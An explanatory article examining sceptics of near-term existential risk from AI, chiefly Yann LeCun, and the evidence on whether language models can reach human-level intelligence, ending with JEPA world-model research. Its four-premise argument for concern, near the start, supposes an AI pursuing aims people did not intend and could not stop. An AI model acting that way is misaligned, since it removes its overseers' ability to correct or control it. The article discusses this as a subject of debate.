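# The case against near-term existential risk from superintelligent AI, and the claim that AI is "too stupid, not too smart"

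## What the critics deny, and where their best-known lines come from

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and computer scientists and philosophers have since argued that machines more capable than people could pose an existential risk. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, have raised the same worry. Other researchers think the fear is misplaced. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.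 The sceptics' much-quoted line that the trouble with computers is that they are too stupid comes from Pedro Domingos, a professor of computer science at the University of Washington.

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that rivals humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either, so people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. Developers then usually train them further with feedback and give them tools. Scaling means improving a model by adding data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and computing power, without changing its design.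 An agent is an AI system that uses tools to complete a task in several steps, such as finding a bug in a program, rewriting the code and running the tests.

### The argument for concern, in four premises

The case for worrying about superintelligence soon rests on four claims:

- Arrival: people may soon build human-level AI.
- Leap: superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI.
- Control: such a system might pursue aims that people did not intend and could not stop.
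- Priority: this danger deserves serious effort now.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, asserted all four premises in posts of November 2026, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) summarises. He wrote that superintelligence is very close, that AI can soon automate its own research and improve itself without human help, that people would find such a system very hard to control, and that the choices of the next twelve months will set humanity's course. He combines arrival and leap by going straight to superintelligence. Some critics divide the argument into more than four premises. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a sceptical talk from 2016, lists as a separate premise that computers still have plenty of room to get smaller and faster, which would support both arrival and leap.

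Because these premises use the words "may" and "might", somebody who thinks that human-level AI will probably take fifty years has not yet denied the arrival premise. To deny it, he would also have to think the chance of a much earlier date is too small to matter. A person could accept the other three premises and still reject priority, believing that nobody can do useful work on the problem yet. Somebody who rejects the leap could still want safeguards on machines that are only as capable as people.

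### Domingos, Ng and LeCun in their own words

Domingos's line was in circulation by 30 April 2015, when UW CSE, his university's computer science department, summarised a campus newspaper article about him and his colleague Dan Weld. The summary quoted him as saying of machines that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world." On page 286 of *The Master Algorithm*, his 2015 book on machine learning for general readers, the same words end a sentence that begins with people's worry that computers will get too smart and take over.

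The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later quoted Domingos's whole sentence in the New York Times to support her own point that people will trust AI systems too much without knowing their limits. The blog post *Smart* reproduces the passage. The law professor Ryan Calo also used the sentence, but with "artificial intelligence" in place of "computers". Domingos returned to the idea in the Portuguese newspaper Expresso in June 2023. *Professor at the UWashington says that the biggest risk of artificial intelligence* (2023) gives an English version, in which he says he knows of no case of damage from AI that was too intelligent, while the damage from AI that lacks intelligence is "immeasurable".

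The short form, that AI is "too stupid, not too smart", omits half of what Domingos said. His complaint is about the present: people have already put incompetent machines in charge of things. In the department's 2015 summary, he describes the problem "at this stage". The same summary describes "strong" AI, meaning machines with multipurpose intelligence, as a long way off and adds that it would require safeguards. Taken alone, then, the sentence leaves open whether machines might later become too smart. Domingos doesn't fear that because machines work toward goals that people set, which is a separate argument. The subtitle of his 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, gives his conclusion: "AI will serve our species, not control it."

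The comparison with Mars comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and in early 2015 worked for the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he explained that he doesn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars." He said overpopulation there might be a pressing issue hundreds of years from now, once people have colonised the planet, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He reused the comparison several times. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, which he wrote himself, he applied it to "evil superintelligence" and added that nobody has even landed on Mars yet.

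Ng also said in the 2015 interview that he saw no path "for the software we write to turn evil", and he told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017) that there is "no clear path to how AI can become sentient". Malice and sentience are different from ability. A machine could in principle rival people at every intellectual task without feeling anything, and the control premise requires only a machine with the wrong aim, even if that aim isn't evil. Ng's 2015 claim about human-level AI was milder. He said it would take "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now", and his evidence was machine translation. The systems of the day had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that the human learning algorithm had to be very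 different.

LeCun was already comparing AI with cats in 2023. In May 2024, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI wrote of the need to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied on X that before this became urgent, people needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat (reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*). He chose the cat because it has a mental model of the physical world, has persistent memory, and can plan and, to some extent, reason. He made the comparison again in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Mind Matters dates to 11 October 2024, and called the idea that AI will soon endanger humanity "complete B.S." A week later, at Columbia University, he said that existing systems "don't understand the world as well as a housecat" (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will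 Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*).

LeCun's May remark was about designs that nobody has, while in October he was rating existing systems. People quote the remarks interchangeably, but the October rating could stop being true as systems improve, even if nobody has found the design he asked for in May, or at least not one that he accepts.

LeCun told Forlini at the start of October 2026 that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. On 12 October, he said in Seoul that present AI is not smart enough to control people and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful machine to appear suddenly, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

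LeCun repeated the cat comparison in November. An Anthropic mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk had declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do. "And let's not talk about cats," he wrote, as quoted by NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". By then he was conceding, at least for the sake of the joke, that a machine could do extraordinary mathematics, and he based the comparison on physical skill.

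Two more critics help show how varied the camp is. Oren Etzioni, who ran Paul Allen's AI institute, told GeekWire in 2016 that existential risk was "way overblown" and that AI turning evil was improbable and "hundreds of years in the future". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley and now in Paris, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". He does not mind people discussing it as such, but he objects to it becoming the dominant way of talking about AI, which he thinks harms technological development and young people.

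The table sets these positions against the four premises. A dash means that the critic's remarks above do not address the premise.

| Critic | Arrival | Leap | Control | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun | Denies it for language models; thinks another design can get there | Denies it: progress is gradual | Denies it | Denies it |
| Domingos | Strong AI is "a long way off" (department's summary, 2015) | – | Denies it | Denies it: incompetent machines are the real problem |
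| Ng | Needs quite different algorithms | – | Denies it for present software; allows for it in the far future | Denies it: no productive work to do yet |
| Etzioni | – | – | Calls it improbable, and centuries away | Denies it |
| Jordan | – | Treats superintelligence as science fiction | – | Denies it: the talk itself does harm |

All five reject the priority premise, for largely unrelated reasons. Only LeCun disputes the leap directly. He worries instead about corporate power. At Columbia, he named control of AI by a handful of companies as the main risk. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, recounts that in the Fortune interview LeCun was more troubled that dominant companies might shape regulation to keep out smaller rivals than by extinction.

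### What "no path" can mean

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a law review essay, Calo (2017) writes that prominent voices in AI see "simply no path toward machine intelligence that rivals our own" across all domains. This is his own description of a group of critics, and the footnote cites a magazine article and a remark by the Australian computer scientist Mary Anne Williams. He mentions LeCun a few lines later, for the separate point that computers lack the drive to dominate, and Domingos two pages after that, for the "too stupid" line. A common summary of the sceptical case attributes to both men the claim that there is no path to human-level AI, and a hurried reader of Calo's essay could easily do the same.

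At Columbia in October 2024, LeCun said that human-level intelligence in machines is possible and a goal worth pursuing. He dislikes the term AGI, but only because he thinks human intelligence is itself highly specialised; he prefers "Advanced Machine Intelligence". He objects to language models as the route to it. According to TechSpot's report on the Wall Street Journal interview, he said they lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and will never lead to true AGI.

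Domingos is further still from the summary. The central conjecture of *The Master Algorithm* is that "a single, universal learning algorithm" could derive all knowledge from data, and he presents a system of his own as a large step toward it. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, attacked the conjecture in SIAM News' *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015). He found the arguments for it incoherent, because each of them relies on a different sense of "single", "universal" or "algorithm". Domingos appeals, for instance, to the uniform structure of the brain's cortex, and yet he is willing to accept as his Master Algorithm a program that calls on many very different algorithms and combines their votes. Davis may well be right about this. But somebody who makes such a conjecture, good or bad, does not think that machines have to stay stupid, and Domingos's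 remedy for stupid machines is more intelligence. (Davis, for all his objections, shares Domingos's belief that computers will not develop their own goals and turn on people.)

The phrase "no path" can mean at least four things, and they have very different consequences for risk, so nobody can assess the claim without knowing which one is meant.

It can mean that human-level AI is impossible in principle. If so, the arrival premise is false, and the leap and control premises no longer apply. This is the only reading that would settle the question permanently, but none of the five critics in the table asserts it. In 2015, Ng expected that computers would some day be capable even of creativity. Some dangers would also remain if human-level AI were impossible. A machine that never learns to drive as well as a teenager might still be better than any human at breaking into computer networks.

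It can mean that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI, which is LeCun's claim. If he is right, forecasts that extend the progress of today's models to human level are wrong. The risk then depends on how soon somebody finds a different design, and LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build one. Researchers might also use language models to speed up that search, even if the models never reach human level themselves. This reading weakens one argument for early arrival but does not affect the control premise.

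Or it can mean that nobody knows a working design, as in LeCun's post of May 2024 and Ng's remark about different algorithms. This claim is only about what people know at the time, so scaling could still turn out to work, since a method can be sufficient before anybody knows that it is. If the claim is true, safety researchers have no concrete machine to study, which is a real difficulty for the priority premise. But it doesn't set a minimum wait, because a missing idea could turn up next year or in a century.

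Finally, it can mean that human-level AI will not come within some stated number of years. If true, this removes the danger for that long, but whether that is long enough depends on how much time people need to prepare. A delay of ten years would be little help if working out reliable safeguards took fifteen. Etzioni's "hundreds of years", which he said of AI turning evil, would be enough on almost any view. A claim that states a number of years is also the easiest of the four to check against events, but LeCun's comparisons with cats don't include one.

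## LeCun's arguments that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence

LeCun has four main reasons for thinking that language models will not reach human-level intelligence: their errors accumulate as an answer gets longer, text contains too little data, language leaves out most of what people know, and a system that predicts words cannot plan. The oldest of these arguments dates from 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and he has since changed the numbers in another. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics. He said those tasks involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

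### Errors that compound

Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and predict each token from the text before it. In March 2023 LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a New York University debate. He explained his reasoning in posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. In his argument, the correct answers form a tree that branches at every token, and e is the probability that any given token leaves the tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if no token leaves the tree. If e is the same for every token, whatever came before, the probability that the answer is correct is (1 − e)^n.

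| Error rate per step (e) | Success at 100 steps | At 1,000 steps | At 10,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically nil | about 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | about 690 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 6,900 steps |

Suppose a model makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then do lasting damage, so the model moves from the first row to the second and completes 37% of thousand-step tasks instead of 0.004%. At 10,000 steps it again fails almost every time. Repairing this fixed share of mistakes lets the model handle tasks ten times longer, but its success rate still falls exponentially with task length. LeCun allowed for something like this in his posts, writing that training can make e smaller but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely."

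In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same formula. If p is the chance of getting a step right and s is the desired success rate, the longest feasible task is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, which gives the values in the last column. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer.

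The formula also applies to people, who have some chance of making a mistake at each step of a long calculation. So an error rate above zero cannot by itself keep a machine below human level. LeCun must also claim that people limit their lasting errors in some way that autoregressive models cannot.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a project page on a Stanford computer science site, lists three assumptions behind LeCun's argument: the error rate is constant, errors are independent of each other, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

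Whether a model can recover depends partly on what counts as leaving the tree. A model can write a false step, then write that it is false and correct it, reaching a right answer despite some wrong tokens. The formula is therefore too pessimistic if e counts every wrong token. Counting only the mistakes that the model never repairs avoids this objection, but then e can't be estimated by counting visible errors. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats the problem as structural, on the grounds that a model cannot roll back an early error. The model indeed cannot delete the wrong token, but it can correct the error in later text.

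Some evidence suggests that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, read a sample of agents' transcripts, including 31 failed attempts by GPT-4. They judged that models had become markedly better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback, which makes sense, since an agent has to notice a mistake before it can fix it.

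The result depends heavily on whether errors are independent. If a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half, its average error rate is 1%, as in the first row of the table. But it completes half of all thousand-step tasks, because its errors are concentrated in the other half. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) departs from the formula in another way, proposing that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk and that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text. Only the slower growth would make long texts much more likely to be free of errors. If errors are independent, spreading the same total risk unevenly over the tokens changes almost nothing.

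All of these changes make LeCun's formula look too pessimistic, but Sinha and colleagues found models that did worse than it predicts. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the model was given both the facts and the plan, any error had to come from carrying out the plan. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

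The researchers then altered the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more wrong totals they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and much larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 had the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a network trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. One error made the next more likely, so errors in these models were not independent.

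The effect disappeared in Qwen3's "thinking" models, which had learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team also measured how many additions a model could chain in one turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly, chained at most six. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

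I find it hard to square LeCun's diagnosis with these numbers, one might say, but the numbers come from a very simple task.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 both generate text one token at a time, so that property cannot explain the difference between six steps and two thousand. But adding numbers is very different from real work, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world tasks.

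Agents' results on realistic tasks are harder to interpret. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed METR's suite of 170 software and reasoning tasks, in which a task's length is the time a person needs to complete it. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would reach 90% only on tasks of about nine minutes, and 99% on tasks of under a minute. Ord's model fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, and he took this as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the model implied. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half,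 which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. He estimated the parameter at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. This result persuaded Ord, who gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

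He may have given it up too soon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of this kind cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task. For example, the imaginary model that errs at 2% of steps on half its tasks has a constant error rate within every task, yet its overall success curve flattens as if the rate were falling. Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. If the failure rate is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, two successes on the shorter task are more likely. In an earlier release of METR's data, the results for five frontier models pointed to a rising rate. In the newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao adds that the apparent rise could also mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

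Nobody knows yet whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. LeCun still has a point about reliability. Ord notes that two curves fit the data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time. Compounding error may be a serious limit for work that needs such reliability and that nobody can check along the way. But training has already moved that limit a long way, and the formula doesn't determine how much further it can move.

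LeCun was still calling these models doomed in September 2025. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes him adding, "They are not controllable." This remark is awkward for him because he is sceptical of the control premise. If he is right that language models can't be controlled but wrong about how capable they can become, his remark supports the case for worrying about AI risk.

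### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun also argues that language models learn from the wrong kind of data, which would be a problem even for a model that never made errors. He supports this by comparing the text that a language model trains on with what a small child sees. His numbers have changed over time. The earlier row below comes from his March 2024 conversation with Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), and the later one from a video interview that IT之家 reports.

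| Version | Text used in training | A child's vision by age four | Child to model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes | 16,000 waking hours × 20 MB per second ≈ 10^15 bytes | about 50 to 1 |
| Later | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes | 16,000 waking hours × 2 MB per second ≈ 10^14 bytes | about equal |

Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, explains the figure of 20 megabytes per second as the output of two eyes with a million nerve fibres each, at ten bytes per fibre per second. In Paris in July 2026, LeCun said that a four-year-old has taken in about as much visual data as there is text in a language model's training set, and that a person would need about 400,000 years to read that text, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

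The child is no longer estimated to have fifty times as much data as the model, mostly because the assumed flow through the optic nerve fell by a factor of ten. An estimate that can change that much is weak support for a claim about quantity, and if the totals are equal, they don't show that language models are short of data. The remaining claim is that the child's data is of a different kind, and teaches something about gravity and solid objects that the model's data does not.

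Bytes are a poor measure of how much can be learned from data. At two megabytes a second, an hour spent looking at a blank wall delivers about seven gigabytes and teaches a child next to nothing. LeCun answers the complaint that video is redundant by arguing that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In this method, a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its input from the rest, which works only if the parts depend on each other. This is a good answer, but it implies that the estimate should measure learnable regularity, and LeCun's doesn't do that for video or for text. His own research also shows that having more bytes doesn't necessarily make learning easier. LeCun (2026) told the journal *Daedalus* that self-supervised learning from video had turned out to be "much harder than from text."

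A commenter on the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people. Somebody blind from birth receives none of the 10^14 bytes of visual data and still has human intelligence, so vision isn't necessary. LeCun could reply that blind people still have touch, which he told Fridman has a bandwidth similar to that of sight. The example therefore refutes the claim that a mind needs visual data, but not the claim that it needs some rich contact with the physical world. Human cases can't settle that second claim because no one has ever grown up on text alone.

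A comparison of language alone gives LeCun better support. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper limit on what a child hears at about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, trained on about a trillion tokens, over 10,000 times as much. Children learn more from each sentence, whether because of their senses, their inherited brain structure or a better way of learning. Ng noticed the same gap in machine translation in 2015, and it's a reason to look for other designs. But it doesn't show that language models must stay behind, because they can train on far more text than a child could read.

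### What text leaves out

The claim about kind has its fullest statement in a 2022 essay that LeCun wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning. Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language*, reason roughly as follows:

- Language is one way of representing things among several. It is good at discrete objects and their relations, and poor at irregular shapes, motion and physical skill.
- People understand sentences because they share a nonlinguistic understanding of the world that the sentences are about.
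- A system that learns only from text gets only what language carries.
- So its understanding stays shallow, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe."

They accept that such a system must pick up skills, such as explaining a joke or working out a logic puzzle, to predict the next word well. But they argue that explaining a thing differs from being able to do it, and they compare the system to a student who knows the jargon but has never been in the laboratory.

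Some of Browning and LeCun's evidence is now out of date. In 2022 they wrote that language models had the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph, and could explain long division but not perform it. They presented these failures as signs of a limit in language itself. Three years later GPT-5 kept a running total over two thousand additions, so at least these failures turned out to be limits of the systems of the day.

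Fridman raised the main objection in his conversation with LeCun. He suggested that although people rarely write down that cups fall, they make fun of somebody who knocks one over, and a trillion such jokes might contain enough information to work out gravity. LeCun disagreed, saying that most of what babies learn about the world is "just not present in text." Both men were relying on intuition. *How important is language for human like intelligence* (Lupyan et al., 2026) offers some evidence on a related point. Many researchers had thought that a learner needs certain abilities before it can acquire language, such as working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, or grasping that anybody who understands "Mary loves John" can understand "John loves Mary". Language models start without these abilities and acquire them while learning to produce language. That should make people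 cautious about claiming that text cannot teach something. But these abilities are closely related to language, unlike physical skills such as pouring water without spilling it.

The other objection is that leading models no longer learn from text alone. LeCun told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text." He may be right, but the leading companies also train their models on images and on feedback about their answers, and as agents the models use tools and receive the results.

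LeCun has tried to extend the argument to newer systems. In 2024 he called the visual parts of language models "basically hacks", because developers convert pictures into tokens and feed them to a network that has not learned how the world works. In Paris in 2026 he said that a model that knows the world through text and tokenised images still misses most of how the physical world works. The essay's objection was that language leaves out information such as irregular shapes, but a photograph can show those. LeCun now objects to the method of converting everything into tokens and predicting them, so he needs evidence about that method, which the essay doesn't provide.

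LeCun also conceded to Fridman that although intelligence needs grounding in some reality, "it doesn't need to be physical reality. It could be simulated". An agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is getting feedback from its environment. By LeCun's standard, training on such tasks provides some grounding, though in a narrow world of files and commands. It is doubtful that this helps with physical problems involving bottles and staircases, but it does make "no experience" the wrong description of a 2026 coding agent.

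### Planning, and models of the world

LeCun's remaining argument is about how a system uses its knowledge. Brown University (2026) quotes his definition of a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an action "that you imagine taking", and predicts the next state. To plan, the system imagines a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the result, and measures how far that result is from its objective. It repeats this with other sequences and picks the best. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s.

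Longer plans need several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. At the top level, he has to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up from his chair, and so on down to single muscle movements. Nobody could plan the whole trip in muscle movements, partly because they can't know in advance how long the taxi will take.

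LeCun told Lex Fridman in 2024 that language models "certainly can't plan". He said they produce one word after another, like somebody who answers a question while concentrating on something else. When Fridman pressed him, he narrowed the claim. He said a language model can plan a trip, down to the level of detail that words can describe, if it has trained on similar plans, but it can't plan for situations unlike any it has encountered, or plan the physical movements themselves. He also said that nobody knew how to train any AI system to plan at several levels, so this limitation was not specific to language models at the time.

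The comparison with a distracted person fits a model that answers directly, but it is less apt for one that first writes out several thousand words of reasoning. In that reasoning, the model can propose a step, describe the result, identify a problem and try something else. This resembles LeCun's three steps, with sentences in place of a dedicated world model. It is unclear whether the predictions in those sentences are accurate in new situations. A model can correctly describe what happens when somebody drops a bottle because its training data contains thousands of such descriptions, so a correct answer there doesn't show whether it could work out a case it hasn't been trained on.

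*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by a team at Apple, is the best-known experimental challenge to such reasoning. In Sinha and colleagues' summary, it claims that models that reason at length give only an illusion of thinking, since they eventually fail when the experimenters make a task longer. Sinha and colleagues dispute this interpretation. They argue that the models must have had the correct plan, because they followed it for many steps before going wrong, and that they failed only to execute it. The running-total experiment supports this reading, because models there broke down on long tasks even when the researchers had supplied the plan.

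This rebuttal removes a piece of evidence against language models' ability to plan, but it does not show that they plan well, because Sinha and colleagues deliberately took planning out of their task. They acknowledge earlier studies in which language models did worse than conventional planning programs. It is also odd for a reasoner to know a simple procedure and be unable to keep following it. But the failure is a matter of degree, and the thinking models in their tests kept going far longer than the others.

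LeCun's favourite evidence that current AI lacks a world model is that no one has built a fully self-driving car or a robot with an eight-year-old's skills. He also used this evidence against Musk. These facts show that something is missing, but not that language models are the reason, because no other design has produced such a robot either, including the one LeCun favours.

### What remains against the systems of 2026

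LeCun now accepts that language models are good at mathematics and programming, which he attributes to the predictable sequences in those fields. The evidence on compounding error suggests a different explanation. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line, so a model can find its mistakes during training and while it works. The two explanations lead to different predictions about work that consists entirely of words but has no quick test, such as judging whether a business plan will succeed. If LeCun is right, language models should learn to do such work fairly easily wherever the text is predictable. If checking matters more, progress should be slower, as METR's observation that agents struggled without clear feedback suggests. Under either explanation, language models would have uneven abilities for some time.

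LeCun's strongest remaining argument is AI's weakness in the physical world, and how much that matters depends on the definition of human-level AI. If it means rivaling people at nearly all intellectual tasks, a machine doesn't have to be able to clear a dinner table to qualify. To use robots as evidence against the arrival premise, LeCun has to show that the physical understanding they lack is also necessary for intellectual work. He believes it is, and in 2022 he could cite language models' failures at arithmetic and memory as signs of this. Models have since largely overcome those failures, and he hasn't replaced them with an example of an intellectual task that language models will never do.

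## World models, the route to human-level AI that LeCun proposes

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) described the kind of machine he would build instead of a language model. It would learn a world model mostly by watching, and use it to plan. He called the text a position paper and said that others had already formulated almost all of its ideas. The machine's central component is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent something, such as a video frame.

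### How a JEPA plans

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf.

1. A network called the encoder turns the camera image into an embedding.
2. Another network, the predictor, takes this embedding and a possible movement of the arm, and estimates the embedding of the next image. It can look further ahead by using each estimate as the starting point for the next.
3. A cost module scores the predicted outcome. In the simplest version, the cost is the distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of a goal picture, with the cup on the shelf.
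4. The planner searches for the movements with the lowest predicted cost. The arm makes the first one, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

The planner looks for the actions a1, …, aT that minimise ‖P(z; a1, …, aT) − g‖, where z is the current embedding, g is the goal's embedding and P is the predictor.

A system that predicts embeddings doesn't have to guess unpredictable details. A model that predicts pixels has to place every blade of grass in a field, while a JEPA can ignore the grass and track a ball rolling across it. But this creates a problem in training, because the system checks its predictions against embeddings that it produces itself. If the encoder gave every image the same embedding, the predictor would always be right and the model would be useless. Researchers prevent this, for example, by adding a term to the training objective that forces the embeddings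 to spread out.

### V-JEPA 2 and its robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored while he was still at Meta, tested the idea on real robots. The researchers trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, together with the arm's recorded movements. These robot videos had no labels for the task or for whether the robot succeeded.

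The team tested the model on robot arms in two labs that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. The table compares its average success rates with those of Octo, a robot model that learned by imitating recorded behaviour.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a given position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
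| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is a good result for so little robot data, but the researchers helped the planner. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave it pictures of the object in the gripper and near its destination, and the system switched from one goal to the next on a fixed schedule. This may be why it did better at placing a box than at merely grasping one, though it's hard to tell with so few trials. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

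Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that generates video. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes despite considering a tenth as many options. Cosmos also never completed a pick-and-place task. These results support LeCun's view that predicting every visual detail is a poor way to plan. The robot trials provide little evidence about language models, which they did not include.

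V-JEPA 2's predictions get less accurate the further ahead they go, because each one builds on the last. LeCun makes the same objection to language models. The robot limits this error by taking a new picture after every movement, much as a coding agent does by testing its program. So compounding error can't be a reason to rule out language models but not world models.

### Results from 2026

A machine that plans well should find its own intermediate steps. LeCun said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to plan at several levels. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) made early progress on this in *H-JEPA*, a paper from LeCun's company and several universities. They stacked several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below it. The top level plans toward the final goal, and its predictions become goals for the next level down.

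In a simulated maze, using three levels raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. The higher levels tracked the robot's position and dropped the pose of its legs, although nobody had programmed them to do so. This is a small version of planning a trip to Paris without thinking about muscles. However, adding a fourth level lowered the success rate in the maze to 63%, and in tasks that involved handling objects, the higher levels discarded little detail. The team also tested plans using videos of real robots, but only offline.

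*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained a world model to propose actions as well as predict their results. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9%.

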